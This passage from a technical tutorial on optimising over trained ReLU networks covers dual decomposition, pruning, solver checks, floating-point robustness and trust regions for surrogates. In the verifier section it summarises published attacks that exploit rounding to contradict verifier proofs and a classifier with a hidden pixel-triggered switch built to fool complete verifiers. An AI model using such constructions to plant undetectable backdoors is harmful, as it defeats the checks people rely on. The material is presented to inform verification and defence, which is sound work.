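The method can still stop at a local optimum, and it does not prove global optimality. In the running example, the whole objective is convex, so Q is zero. The tangent at the starting point (0.9, 0.1) is x1 − 2·x2 − 1, which is largest at (1, 0). The method stops there with a value of 0, just as gradient ascent did. Liu and Dvorkin applied a difference-of-convex algorithm to data centre scheduling in a 2025 paper that Tong and colleagues cite.

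### Dual decomposition

Dual decomposition gives an upper bound on the maximum, which the local methods do not. It cuts the network between layers and gives each part its own copy of the values that pass across the cut. It then replaces the requirement that the copies be equal with a linear penalty on their difference, so the parts become separate, smaller problems.

For the running example, let g1 and g2 be the second layer's copies of h1 and h2, each between 0 and 1. With prices p1 and p2, the two parts are:

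- maximise −x1 + p1·h1 + p2·h2 over the inputs
- maximise 2·ReLU(g1 + g2 − 0.5) − p1·g1 − p2·g2 over the copies

The two maxima always add up to a valid upper limit, because the copies are equal in the real network, so the multiplier terms cancel and leave the original objective. With both multipliers at zero, the maxima are 0 and 3, so the limit is 3. With p1 = 2 and p2 = 1, the maxima are 1 and 0, so the limit falls to 1. The input (0, 1) reaches this value, which proves that it is optimal.

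In a larger network, the bound rarely matches the value at the best known input. Even with the best Lagrange multipliers, the two copies of a shared variable may disagree, and the parts may be so large that they need relaxing too. Dual decomposition then still gives a proven bound, but proving global optimality requires branching. Bunel and colleagues published a version for ReLU networks in 2020, which Perakis and Tsiourvas list among the methods for obtaining strong relaxations.

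### Pruning the network

Pruning removes weights or whole neurons that contribute little to a network's output. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* compares three methods. Weight pruning removes the smallest weights. Node pruning removes the neurons whose incoming weights have the smallest total size. The third method also removes neurons, but first trains the network with a penalty, called structured perspective regularisation, that pushes all the weights of unneeded neurons towards zero. In each round, all three methods remove a quarter of the remaining weights or neurons and then retrain the network.

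A pruned network has fewer constraints and often fewer binary variables. Removing weights alone is an inefficient way to remove binary variables, because a neuron becomes constant only when it loses all its incoming weights. In the largest and smallest networks tested, removing 80% of the weights eliminated only 13% to 32% of the binary variables.

Pruning also narrows the neuron bounds. With interval arithmetic, the distance between L and U is the sum of each weight's absolute value times the width of its input's range, so setting a weight to zero cannot increase this distance. Retraining changes the remaining weights and can increase it, but in these tests the average distance still fell as pruning increased.

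The tests covered 780 surrogates of a function with two inputs and 260 surrogates of a chemical process, and each problem had a time limit of two hours. Many unpruned networks with 50,000 or more parameters reached that limit. Pruning made the search between 10 and 10,000 times faster, and the gains were largest on large networks. For networks with about 200,000 parameters, the problem became solvable after 60% of the neurons were removed with the special penalty, 80% of the neurons with ordinary node pruning, or 99% of the weights.

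The loss of accuracy from pruning depended mainly on the network's size and shape. Large networks lost little, but removing 99% of the weights from a deep, narrow network with 10,000 parameters raised its error by up to 70 percentage points. Mild weight pruning slightly improved the accuracy of the smallest networks. Pruning also takes time, so for a surrogate that will be used only once, light pruning or none may give the shortest total time.

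The solver can still prove a global optimum, but only for the pruned network. If the connection from h1 to h3 is removed from the running example, a solver can prove that the largest value of h3 + x1 is 1, but the original network reaches 1.5 at (1, 0). Someone testing the original network can still use the pruned one to find promising inputs. Pham and colleagues, whose work the pruning paper summarises, solve the problem on a pruned network and then run the resulting inputs through the original. This gives valid incumbents for the original network but no proven bound.

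### Training for easier optimisation

Training can also produce a surrogate that is easier to optimise from the start. Tsay adds penalties to the training loss that target different causes of long solving times:

- The bound-width penalty is the average distance between L and U.
- The stability penalty measures how far each unstable neuron is from being always active or always inactive.
- The relaxation penalty measures how far the linear relaxation's value lies from the network's true output at training points.

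He compared these with a standard L1 penalty on the sizes of the weights and biases. The table shows results for networks with five layers of 25 neurons, using the weakest setting of each penalty. Solving times are for the two-input Ackley function, a standard test function with many local optima. The solver had a limit of 1,800 seconds. The other two ratios are averages over three test functions, relative to training without a penalty.

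| Penalty | Unstable neurons | Solving time (s) | Test error (ratio) | Training time (ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125 | over 1,800 | 1 | 1 |
| L1 | 123 | 1,304 | 32.9 | 1.7 |
| Bound width | 99 | 470 | 0.78 | 2.5 |
| Stability | 101 | 492 | 0.80 | 3.0 |
| Relaxation | 125 | 592 | 0.90 | 10.9 |
| Bound width and relaxation | 100 | 2.5 | 0.89 | 10.3 |

The relaxation penalty almost eliminated the relaxation's error at the root of the search, but all 125 neurons remained unstable, so the solver still had many variables to branch on. Combining it with the bound-width penalty addressed both problems and cut the solving time to 2.5 seconds. For a five-input function and a network with five layers of 50 neurons, the combination cut the solving time from over 1,800 seconds to 0.5 seconds.

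At this weakest setting, the new penalties also reduced the average test error. Stronger settings gave shorter solving times but less accurate surrogates. With the combined penalty 100 times stronger, the test error of the five-layer networks was 43 times that of networks trained without a penalty. The networks in these tests had at most 250 hidden neurons, so it is unclear whether the same gains are possible in much larger ones.

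Plate and colleagues found that stronger penalties on the size of the weights can also help, by reducing the number of linear regions and making the MILP easier to solve. Removing neurons also leaves fewer possible activation patterns. But a function with fewer pieces may not fit a complicated target well, and networks trained with the L1 penalty were by far the least accurate in Tsay's comparison. That comparison is somewhat unfair to L1, because its penalty sums the weights instead of averaging them, so the same nominal setting has a stronger effect.

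As with pruning, the solver can prove the global optimum of the network trained this way. These methods suit surrogates, which the user can retrain, but they don't help with testing a network whose weights must stay fixed.

### Combining a fast search with a proven bound

A fast search and an exact solver work well together. A practical procedure is to:

1. Run gradient ascent from many starting points, with restarts.
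2. Solve one linear program in the region of the best result, to find the exact best input there.
3. Run the network on that input and give the solver the complete solution as its first incumbent.
4. Let the solver run until its time limit, and report both the incumbent's value and the proven bound.

Tong and colleagues found that Gurobi could spend an hour on wide, deep networks without finding any valid solution, even though any permitted input provides one. Supplying an incumbent avoids this failure.

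Perakis and Tsiourvas tested such starts, using the best of 1,000 random inputs improved by linear programs. On two-layer networks, the starts raised the final value by an average of 4% for the MILP with Fischetti and Jo's bounds and 23% for the MILP with Anderson and colleagues' cuts. Every run with a start returned a solution, while some runs without one had not. But some results were worse with the start, perhaps because it changed the solver's search order. On networks with 500 inputs, three of the four MILP methods ended with the same value, so the solver probably never improved on the starting input.

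A good incumbent does not by itself lower the proven bound. If the MILP is too large for the solver to make progress, linear bound propagation or dual decomposition can provide the bound instead.

A wide gap may still be enough to check a limit. In the running example, if the best input found gives 0.8 and the proven bound is 1.5, then the objective can exceed 0.5 and always stays below 2. It is still unknown whether it can reach 1.2.

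## Checking that the network really gives the reported output

A solver's proof holds only for the constraints it was given, and only within its numerical tolerances. The network running on a particular computer may behave differently. Before trusting the result, the user should therefore run the original network on the reported input, compare its output with the reported one, and test whether the constraints describe the network correctly.

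### Small violations with large effects

Solvers use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a limited number of digits, so they cannot require constraints to hold exactly. They typically accept a binary variable within 0.00001 of a whole number and a constraint violated by up to 0.000001. Many also report a result as optimal once the gap is below 0.01% of the incumbent's value.

Wide neuron bounds magnify the effect of the first of these tolerances. With U = 10,000, a neuron marked inactive can output 0.1. With L = −10,000, an active neuron's output can exceed its pre-activation by 0.1.

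Suppose all three neurons in the running example have these bounds. At the best input, (0, 1), the solver may use h1 = 0.1 instead of 0, h2 = 1.1 instead of 1, and h3 = 0.8 instead of 0.5. It would then report a maximum of 1.6, although the true maximum is 1. With interval bounds, the same tolerance changes the objective by less than 0.0001.

### Exact answers about the wrong network

Bounds that are too narrow silently remove valid inputs, as when the mistaken bound of 0.4 excluded the best input in the running example. Errors in exporting the network are just as hard to notice, because the solver gives an exact answer about a different network. Common causes include:

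- **Input scaling.** The network expects pixel values between 0 and 1, but the optimisation model uses 0 to 255.
- **Order.** Some libraries store an image pixel by pixel and others colour by colour. If the export mixes the two, weights multiply the wrong inputs. Swapping a ReLU and a batch normalisation layer also changes the network.
- **Batch normalisation.** The export uses the statistics of one training batch instead of the stored ones, or omits the small constant that libraries add to the variance.

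### The checks in order

1. Run the reported input through the original network, in the number format and on the hardware that will be used in practice. If real inputs have limited resolution, such as 256 brightness levels, round the input first and confirm that it is still permitted.
2. Compare the values in every layer with the solver's. The first layer that disagrees shows where to look for the error.
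3. Run random permitted inputs through the network and test whether the resulting values satisfy all the constraints. Include extreme inputs, such as corners of the input set and the best results of gradient ascent.
4. If the solver reports that the problem is infeasible, meaning that it has no solution, treat this as a bug unless there are constraints on the output. If there are, remove them and solve again.
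5. Read the solver's status, the incumbent and the proven bound separately. After a timeout, only the proven bound can serve as a safety limit.

The comparison in the second check needs a tolerance. Yao, Su and colleagues (2026) explain in *TAO* that the same network can give slightly different outputs on different hardware, or in repeated runs on one graphics processor, because floating-point sums depend on the order of addition and parallel hardware can change that order. For transformers, they found that the measured differences in single operations were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical worst case. With a tolerance based on repeated runs, the check will therefore detect smaller export errors than with one based on the worst case.

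The third check is likely to catch the mistaken bound of 0.4, because the excluded inputs fill 18% of the square and 20 random inputs have only a 2% chance of all missing them. When a network has hundreds of inputs, the excluded part may be too small for random tests to find, so testing the extreme inputs is important. Any permitted input whose true value clearly exceeds the proven bound also shows that something is wrong.

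### What a replay cannot confirm

Running the reported input through the network (replaying it) checks that it gives the reported output. If the network misclassifies a permitted image, that image is an adversarial example whatever mistakes the solver made. But a replay cannot confirm that no other input gives a more extreme output. With the bound of 0.4, the solver might return (1, 0) with a value of 0. The replay would succeed because the network also gives 0 there, even though (0, 1) reaches 1.

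Developers of verifiers have the same problem. *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) points out that standard benchmarks lack known correct answers, so a false proof can go unnoticed when no tool finds a counterexample. It proposes test problems with hidden counterexamples. Users can similarly test a solver on a question whose answer they know. In the running example, they could check whether the objective can exceed 0.9. If the solver reports that it cannot, the input (0, 1) disproves that result.

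### Contradicting a verifier's claim

Even when the constraints are correct, rounding can make a proof false for the network in use. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for adversarial examples where a verifier had claimed there were none. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier by Tjeng and colleagues, with Gurobi as the solver. A complete verifier in principle always finds either a proof or a counterexample.

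They trained two small classifiers, one for handwritten digits (MNIST) and one for small colour photos (CIFAR-10), each with two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, and each pixel could change by up to 0.1 for digits and 2/255 for photos. They ran both classifiers with five convolution routines from the PyTorch library, two for ordinary processors and three for graphics processors. When they changed one pixel by at most a millionth, the outputs fluctuated irregularly although no ReLU switched on or off, so the fluctuations came from rounding.

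Their search had three steps:

1. Darken a test image until the verifier only just calls it robust. Darkening it by another ten-millionth would change the verdict.
2. Use the verifier to find the permitted image on which the correct class has the smallest lead.
3. Make random changes of up to 0.0000002 to patches of that image, keeping those that reduce the lead, until another class wins.

They tried 32 images from each dataset with all five routines, 320 cases in all, and found an adversarial example in 16 of the 160 digit cases and 66 of the 160 photo cases. Winograd convolution, a fast routine with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of these 82 successes. The search succeeded in all 35 cases where the lead after the second step was below 0.00000083. In 18 of them, the wrong class was already ahead before the random changes began. Most failures started from a larger lead, often because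 the verifier had timed out.

These figures don't show how often proofs fail for ordinary images, because the search moved each image to the edge of robustness. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested ordinary images with a more cautious verifier. On three normally trained networks, it found no contradictions among the approved test images at the standard sizes of change. It found some for specially constructed images, but only with total changes of about 0.000002 or less. Rounding is therefore a concern mainly when the lead is close to zero, and a MILP user can see the lead from the objective value.

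### A network built to mislead the solver

Someone who controls the network's weights can cause much larger errors. The usual 64-bit number format stores about 16 significant digits, so 10¹⁷ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁷. Adding 10¹⁷, −10¹⁷ and 1 in that order gives 1, but adding the 1 before the −10¹⁷ gives 0.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a small network around such a sum. The network adds the 1 last, but users cannot control the order in which a MILP solver calculates. They tested 8,500 combinations of weights in MIPVerify with Gurobi, CPLEX and the open-source GLPK as solvers. An adversarial example existed for every combination, but all three solvers always reported that the problem was infeasible.

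A weight of 10¹⁷ is easy to notice, so the researchers also replaced each huge weight with a product of ordinary-sized weights spread over 20 or 50 layers. All three solvers still gave wrong results on these networks in more than 90% of the tests with the smallest product, and in every test with larger ones.

They then added the construction to a digit classifier as a hidden switch. When the top-left pixel exceeds 0.05, the classifier adds one to its answer, turning a 3 into a 4 and a 9 into a 0. That pixel is zero in every test image, and an attacker may change it by up to 0.1, which is enough to cause an error on every image. MIPVerify reported that only 4.38% of the images were vulnerable, the same figure as for the classifier without the switch.

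Their defence is to change every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. The huge weights no longer cancel exactly, so the switch no longer depends on rounding. About half the time this disables the switch permanently, and the user can deploy the altered network. Otherwise the switch still works, but in their test the verifier detected it for 98.3% of the images. The changes did not reduce the classifier's accuracy. The defence protects against this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expect that others are possible.

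### Safety margins

The easiest remedy is to require a minimum lead, such as 0.001, instead of any lead above zero, or to verify a slightly larger change than necessary. This would probably have stopped the search by Jia and Rinard, whose random changes never overcame a lead of more than 0.00032. But they warn that such a margin is no guarantee, because a network's designer can multiply its outputs by any factor, which multiplies the rounding errors too.

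A margin gives a guarantee if it exceeds a proven bound on the rounding error. Murray computes such a bound for a verifier based on Lipschitz constants, which are maximum rates at which a network's outputs can change as its input changes. The original verifier approves an image if the correct class's lead exceeds the maximum rate times the size of the permitted change. In Murray's version, the lead must also cover the largest possible rounding error over all permitted changes.

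The original verifier used exact arithmetic but did not account for rounding in the network. Murray added 1,000,000 to every neuron in a digit classifier's last hidden layer and adjusted the output layer to subtract the effect. This barely changed the network's accuracy, and the original verifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images. Murray found adversarial examples for 24 of the approved images. His own version of the verifier approved none of the test images. A MILP user could adopt the same rounding limit as a minimum lead, but it would not cover the solver's own errors.

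### Outward rounding and exact arithmetic

Outward rounding means rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the computed range always contains the exact one. A MILP solver can use it to produce safe bounds, but Jia and Rinard note that all the calculations that create the MILP, including the neuron bounds, need it too. The rounding widens the ranges with every operation, so the verifier proves less.

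Murray compared his method with GPUPoly, which combines linear bound propagation with outward rounding. The table shows the percentage of test images that each network classifies correctly and each tool proves robust. The first figure is calculated without accounting for rounding in the network, and the second accounts for 32-bit rounding.

| Images | Murray's method | GPUPoly |
|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.4 → 95.3 | 97.1 → 96.7 |
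| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 79.5 → 79.1 | 49.4 → 17.5 |
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 36.0 → 27.5 | 41.3 → 3.0 |
| Handwritten characters, 47 classes | 71.3 → 70.1 | 54.5 → 0.7 |

GPUPoly's 32-bit figures leave out some of the rounding and would be even lower if they included all of it. The tools also verified different sets of changes, so the loss within each column is more informative than the comparison between columns. Neither tool lost anything with 64-bit numbers, but with 16-bit numbers neither could prove any image robust.

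FMIPVerify, a MILP-based verifier, also accounts for the network's rounding, but its developers tested it only on images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels. The leading tools described earlier offer less protection against rounding errors. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT among the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic in the network and in their own calculations, but PyRAT uses outward rounding for its own calculations.

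Exact arithmetic stores numbers as fractions and never rounds them, but it is slow. Murray computed the photo classifier's Lipschitz constants in 19.5 seconds with tracked rounding errors, compared with tens of hours using exact fractions. An exact MILP solver would also need exact neuron bounds, and its answer would apply only to a network that runs in exact arithmetic. Jia and Rinard knew of no deep learning library that supports exact arithmetic.

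Another option is to change the network so that every weight and activation is a multiple of a fixed step. The program and the verifier can then calculate exactly the same numbers, but the user must train and test a new network. The user can also verify the program code itself, including its number formats, as Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) do in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. Their largest test network has 170,000 parameters, and according to Murray, existing tools solve few of their test problems.

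### Proofs that another program can check

A solver can also output a certificate, a list of numbers that lets a much simpler program check its proof. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) describes such a certificate for linear constraints Av ≤ b, where v lists all the variables, and a claim gᵀv ≤ β. It consists of nonnegative multipliers λ with λᵀA = gᵀ and λᵀb ≤ β. Multiplying each constraint by its multiplier and adding the results proves the claim.

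In the running example, the claim is 2·h3 − x1 ≤ 1. After branching on z3, the case z3 = 1 has this certificate:

| Multiplier | Constraint |
|---|---|
| 2 | h3 ≤ h1 + h2 − 0.5 |
| 1 | h1 ≤ z1 |
| 1 | h1 ≤ x1 − x2 + 1 − z1 |
| 1 | h2 ≤ z2 |
| 1 | h2 ≤ x2 − x1 + 1 − z2 |
| 1 | −x1 ≤ 0 |

The weighted sum of these constraints simplifies to 2·h3 − x1 ≤ 1. When z3 = 0, the constraints h3 ≤ 0 and −x1 ≤ 0 give the stronger bound 2·h3 − x1 ≤ 0. The checker verifies both sums and confirms that the two cases cover every possibility. If a case has no solution, the weighted sum instead cancels all the variables and leaves a contradiction, such as 0 ≤ −1.

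The checker uses exact fractions, so any rounding errors by the solver do not matter. If the solver's multipliers are slightly off, the variables may not cancel exactly, but the checker can use the variables' known limits to bound what is left over. For example, if 0.0001·h1 is left over and h1 is at most 1, adding 0.0001 to the bound is enough.

The main difficulty is the number of certificates. A search with 70,000 subproblems, about the average for one of Fischetti and Jo's networks, ends in roughly 35,000 cases that each need a certificate. The neuron bounds and any cuts need them too. Gokavarapu proposes reusing certified constraints across cases and combining all the certificates into a single proof, but outlines experiments without reporting results. Even a complete certificate only proves a claim about the constraints, so the user still has to check that the constraints match the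 network and allow for rounding when the network runs.

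## Keeping the optimised input realistic

Running the network on the reported input confirms the network's output, but does not show that the input could occur in practice or that the output is correct. Exploiting the network's errors is the aim when testing it, but a risk when using it as a surrogate, because the optimiser can return a bad decision that the network wrongly scores well.

In *Constraint Learning to Define Trust Regions in Predictive-Model Embedded Optimization* (2022), Shi, Emadikhiav and colleagues trained a network to predict critics' scores from a wine's chemical properties, then searched for the properties with the highest predicted score. The result combined high acidity with high pH, although more acidic wines have a lower pH. In *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates* (2021), optimising an engine design with a surrogate network gave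 negative predicted emissions.

### Why the best-scoring input is overrated

Let f be the true function, f̂ the surrogate and x* the input that maximises f̂. The optimisation bias is f̂(x*) − f(x*). Fang and Serra take the term from a 2017 paper by Lombardi and colleagues.

The bias tends to be positive when maximising, because an input is more likely to be selected if the surrogate overestimates its value. Suppose several candidates are equally good and the surrogate is unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ. The optimiser selects the candidate with the largest error, whose score is too high by about 1.5σ on average with 10 candidates and 2.5σ with 100.

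The choice itself does no harm here because all the candidates are equally good. But if one of two candidates is truly better by σ, the worse one still gets the higher score 24% of the time.

The argument doesn't depend on normal errors. Let x° be the truly best input. The surrogate rates x* at least as highly as x°, and the true value of x* is at most that of x°, so:

f̂(x*) − f(x*) ≥ f̂(x°) − f(x°)

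The bias is therefore at least as large as the surrogate's error at the true best input. If that error is zero on average over repeated training runs, the average bias cannot be negative. A surrogate that flattens the true function's peak, as small networks sometimes do, can make the average bias negative. In minimisation, the signs reverse and the predicted value tends to be too low.

The usual accuracy test doesn't measure this bias. It averages errors over held-out examples that resemble the training data, whereas the solver picks a single input, often at the edge of the input set.

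A similar problem arises when the surrogate is part of a constraint, such as a limit on predicted energy use. The solver then tends to choose inputs whose energy use the surrogate underestimates, so their actual energy use may exceed the limit.

### A marketing budget with a known answer

Fang and Serra measured the bias on the advertising problem described earlier, in which a firm divides a budget among eight channels and chooses one social media platform. They wrote the true revenue function themselves, so they could compare each prediction with the correct value. In their function, extra spending on a channel brings diminishing returns. Social media spending raises revenue only up to a point that depends on the platform, after which more spending reduces it.

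One platform shows why this is hard to learn. Its effect peaks at a spend of 30 and disappears by 60, while the data include spends of up to 300. Only about 320 of the 8,000 training examples should therefore fall where it has any effect, yet the formula's best plan uses this platform.

The experiment used 1,900 networks, covering every combination of 19 widths, 10 pruning rates from 0 to 90% and 10 random starts. Each network had two hidden layers of equal width, from 10 to 1,000 neurons per layer, and was briefly trained again after pruning. Gurobi then searched for the plan with the highest predicted revenue for a budget of 500, with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and the true revenue of the plan it found was calculated.

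The largest unpruned networks predicted about as well as small ones. The most accurate networks were wide ones with 80% or 90% of their weights removed. Of the 190 combinations of width and pruning rate, 34 were efficient, meaning that no other combination had both fewer weights and a lower prediction error.

Among the efficient networks, three things happened as the number of weights grew:

- The true revenue of the chosen plan tended to rise, but the gains became small.
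- The optimisation bias was usually positive and tended to shrink.
- Solving time rose steadily.

The predicted revenue slowly fell towards the true revenue. This is useful because a firm can see its predicted optimum without knowing the true function. If the prediction keeps falling as the networks grow, a larger network may be worth trying. However, a stable prediction does not prove that the bias is gone, because networks trained on the same data can share the same errors.

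Choosing an accurate network helped, but did not guarantee a good decision. Among the efficient combinations, the correlation between true revenue and the logarithm of the prediction error was −0.95. Across all combinations except those with the worst predictions, it weakened to −0.79, which leaves more than a third of the variation in true revenue unexplained. Another 119 combinations were not efficient but had a similar number of weights to those that were. Of these, 104 led to lower true revenue than efficient networks of the same size, and 15 led to higher.

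This is one synthetic problem with one budget and one set of market conditions. The data were also unusually clean, with random noise of about 1 on revenues in the thousands. Real sales data would probably produce larger errors and a larger bias.

### Bounds and the convex hull

The simplest restriction keeps each input between its smallest and largest observed values. It adds no variables and works well if the data cover all combinations of values, as data from a planned set of simulations may. But it would not have prevented the impossible wine, whose acidity and pH could each be within the observed range.

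The convex hull of the observed inputs is the smallest convex set that contains them all. If the observations are x₁, …, x_N, an input x is in the hull when:

- x = λ₁x₁ + … + λ_N·x_N
- λ₁ + … + λ_N = 1
- every λᵢ is at least 0

Every permitted input is a weighted average of observed ones. The constraints that enforce this are linear and need no binary variables, but they add one continuous variable per observation, which can slow the solver when there are many observations.

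Suppose the data for the running example contain the inputs (0, 0), (0.1, 0.7), (0.7, 0.1) and (1, 1). Bounds from the data still allow the whole square, so the best input remains (0, 1), with a value of 1. The convex hull of the data excludes that corner, so the best input becomes (0.1, 0.7), with a value of 0.1. This is an observed input because the objective is convex, but in other problems the best input may be a weighted average of observed inputs.

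The engine designers added a convex hull constraint to correct the negative emissions in their results. They observed that it also made the problem somewhat easier by confining the search to a small part of the original input set. To benefit fully, a MILP user should compute the neuron bounds with linear programs or MILPs that include the hull constraints, because interval arithmetic on the separate input ranges ignores them.

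With many inputs, the hull can be too restrictive. *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (2021) cites evidence that in high dimensions, networks make most of their successful predictions outside the hull of their training data. It therefore proposes enlarging the hull by adding a shift s, of size at most ε, to the weighted average. The constraints stay linear with either the L∞ or the L1 limit described earlier. A larger ε allows more new solutions but gives less protection against bad predictions.

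### Empty areas inside the hull

A convex hull can also be too permissive. If a machine has only run at 20 or 80 revolutions per minute, the hull includes 50, for which there are no data. Data arranged in a ring or curved band leave similar gaps inside the hull, and a single outlier can stretch it across a large empty area.

In *Obey validity limits of data-driven models*, Schweidtmann, Weber and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on each of eight two-dimensional datasets, then minimised its output within the convex hull of the data. On a banana-shaped dataset, the solver returned a point in the empty area inside the curve. The network predicted −5.2 there, but the true value was about 3.3.

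Their alternative is a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the data. It places a bell-shaped bump on selected observations and permits an input only where the weighted sum of the bumps is high enough:

Σ αᵢ·exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) ≥ ρ

Training sets the weights αᵢ and the threshold ρ, while the user chooses γ, which controls the width of the bumps. On the banana data, this restriction gave a prediction of −4.3 with an error of only 0.11. The error was smaller than with the hull on five of the eight datasets, equal on two and slightly larger on one.

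The support vector machine constraint is curved, so it cannot be included in a MILP. Schweidtmann and colleagues solved every problem in under a second with a formulation designed for their own global solver, though the hull was still faster than the support vector machine. With a standard formulation, the same solver took less than 4 seconds using the hull, but between 140 seconds and the 1,000-second limit using the support vector machine.

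To choose between the two restrictions, they first look for holes and separate clusters in the data. Their test grows a ball around each observation and records which gaps persist as the balls begin to overlap. If it finds no holes or separate clusters, they use the hull. But a banana shape has neither, so this procedure would choose the hull in the case where its error was largest.

### Comparing trust regions

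Shi and colleagues call such restrictions trust regions. They proposed three new ones and compared them with existing methods. Their most successful proposal uses an isolation forest, a collection of decision trees that repeatedly split the data at random values. Unusual inputs tend to be separated from the other observations after fewer splits than typical ones. The restriction therefore requires the input to pass through more than a set number of splits in every tree. A MILP can express this with one binary variable for each end point of each tree.

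Their second proposal is a quadratic constraint on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input is from the average observation while allowing for correlations between inputs. In the wine example, high acidity with high pH is far from the average by this measure, even if neither value is unusual alone. The third proposal is to limit the distance to the nearest observations. This constraint can follow curved data but needs binary variables to select those observations.

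The experiments covered 210 problems, combining 70 datasets from seven known functions with three types of surrogate (linear regression, random forests and neural networks). The aim was to minimise each function. The table shows the average improvement over restricting each input only to its range. The first figure is the proportional reduction in the gap between the function's true value at the chosen input and its true minimum.

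| Restriction | Gap to the true minimum closed | Prediction error removed |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 73.0% | 81.6% |
| One-class support vector machine | 62.1% | 75.2% |
| Distance to the nearest observation | 58.2% | 62.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 46.2% | 52.4% |
| Convex hull | 43.9% | 49.9% |
| Distance from the data's main directions of variation | 21.3% | 23.3% |

A user could also skip the optimisation and reuse the best observed input. When the surrogate was a neural network, unrestricted optimisation beat this option on average for only one of the seven functions, while optimisation restricted by the isolation forest beat it for five.

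On a function with four inputs, the solver finished most problems within two seconds, except those that used a support vector machine to restrict the input. With that restriction and a linear regression surrogate, it proved optimality within an hour for only two of ten datasets.

These tests probably favour restricting the search to inputs near the data, because the data were centred on the true minimum. In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues removed the observations closest to the minimum, and the isolation forest again did best. But the remaining data still surrounded the minimum. If the best decision lies well outside the existing data, any of these restrictions may exclude it.

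### Restricting inputs and outputs together

Zhu and Burer (2024), in *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning*, extend the convex hull to include the outputs. If yᵢ is the observed output for xᵢ, they add one more equation with the same weights:

f̂(x) = λ₁y₁ + … + λ_N·y_N

The input must still match a weighted average of observed inputs, and the prediction must now match a weighted average of observed outputs. If there are other constraints, the standard version uses only observations that satisfy them.

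Their one-input example can be worked by hand. It minimises f(x) = (x − 1.75)² for x between 0 and 4, with observations at 1, 1.75, 2.25 and 3. The surrogate is the best-fitting straight line, f̂(x) = 0.5x − 0.406.

| Restriction | Chosen x | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.41 | 3.06 |
| Convex hull of inputs | 1 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| Joint hull of inputs and outputs | 1.375 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

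The joint hull gives the least attractive prediction but the best true value. At x = 1, the observed output is 0.56, so the hull excludes the line's prediction of 0.09. Even so, the best observed input, 1.75, is better than all three choices.

Zhu and Burer ran 37,800 experiments on seven known functions, using random forests, boosted trees and neural networks as surrogates. They compared the median difference between the predicted and true values at the chosen input. The joint hull had the smallest error for six of the seven functions when observations were spread evenly over the input set, and for all seven when observations were concentrated around the true minimum. Depending on the function and the sampling, its error was between 6% and 102% of the error with bounds alone.

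The isolation forest was less reliable here than in the earlier study. For two functions with evenly spread observations, its error was 20% and 47% larger than with bounds alone. The joint hull did not always bring the chosen input closest to the true minimum, and enlarging it almost always increased the prediction error. According to Zhu and Burer, the joint hull takes little more time than the ordinary hull and less than the isolation forest.

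A smaller error is partly due to a limit on the predictions. The surrogate predicts a weighted average of observed values, so it can never predict a value better than the best one observed. The chosen input may still turn out better than that in reality.

### Averaging several networks

Another remedy is to train several networks from different random starts and maximise their average output. The average of K independent errors has a standard deviation of σ/√K. With four networks and ten equally good candidates, the expected bias would therefore fall from about 1.5σ to 0.8σ.

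In practice the errors are correlated, because the networks are trained on the same data. If the correlation between any two networks' errors is 0.5, the bias falls only to about 1.2σ. Far from the training data, all the networks may be wrong in the same direction.

The average is linear in the networks' outputs, so it fits easily into a MILP. But four networks need four times as many constraints as one and up to four times as many binary variables, and solving time may grow much faster than that. Fang and Serra mention averaging as a remedy but do not test it in their case study. A single, more accurate network with the same total number of neurons might work just as well.

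Disagreement between networks can also reveal doubtful predictions. Schweidtmann and colleagues cite earlier work that rejects designs on which several models disagree too much. For two networks, the linear constraints f̂₁(x) − f̂₂(x) ≤ δ and f̂₂(x) − f̂₁(x) ≤ δ limit the disagreement to δ. Maximising the lowest prediction is more cautious and needs no further binary variables.

### Retraining on the chosen inputs

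If the user can evaluate the true function, even at some expense, one evaluation at x* measures the optimisation bias there directly. The result can also improve the surrogate:

1. Find the surrogate's best input.
2. Evaluate the true function there by simulation or experiment.
3. Add the result to the training data and retrain.
4. Repeat until the predicted and true values agree closely enough.

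This places new data where the surrogate's errors affect the decision. But once one overrated input is corrected, another may score highest. If each round corrects only the top score among the ten equally good candidates from the earlier example, the first winner is overrated by 1.5σ on average and the second by 1.0σ. About half the candidates start out overrated, so correcting them all takes about five evaluations. Retraining a real network also changes its predictions elsewhere, so the number of rounds is hard to predict.

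Each round requires a true evaluation, more training, new neuron bounds and a new MILP. *Why and When Neural Networks Improve Local Approximation in Optimization* (2026) describes methods that reduce the training needed by starting from the previous network's weights. These methods work within a trust region around the current point, so the surrogate only has to be accurate there. Because the search is local, it may miss a better input elsewhere.

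Even when the predicted and true values agree at x*, a better input may exist that the solver missed because the surrogate underestimates its value. Some evaluations should therefore go to inputs far from existing data, even if their predicted values are lower.

### When the unusual input is the finding

Keeping the search close to past data can make a safety test miss the failures it is meant to find. Failures often involve rare combinations that are absent from the training data, and a data-based restriction is especially likely to exclude these inputs. In the running example, suppose we want to check that the objective never exceeds 0.5. Searching the convex hull of the four observations above gives a maximum of 0.1, which appears to confirm the claim, but the network reaches 1 at (0, 1), outside the hull.

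The proof is correct for the hull, but the claim was about the whole square. The input set has to match the claim. If a manufacturer says a controller is safe at every combination of speed and temperature within stated limits, the test must cover all of them, including those nobody has recorded. If the claim covers only conditions similar to past operation, a hull or trust region may be appropriate, but anyone reporting the result should state the restriction.

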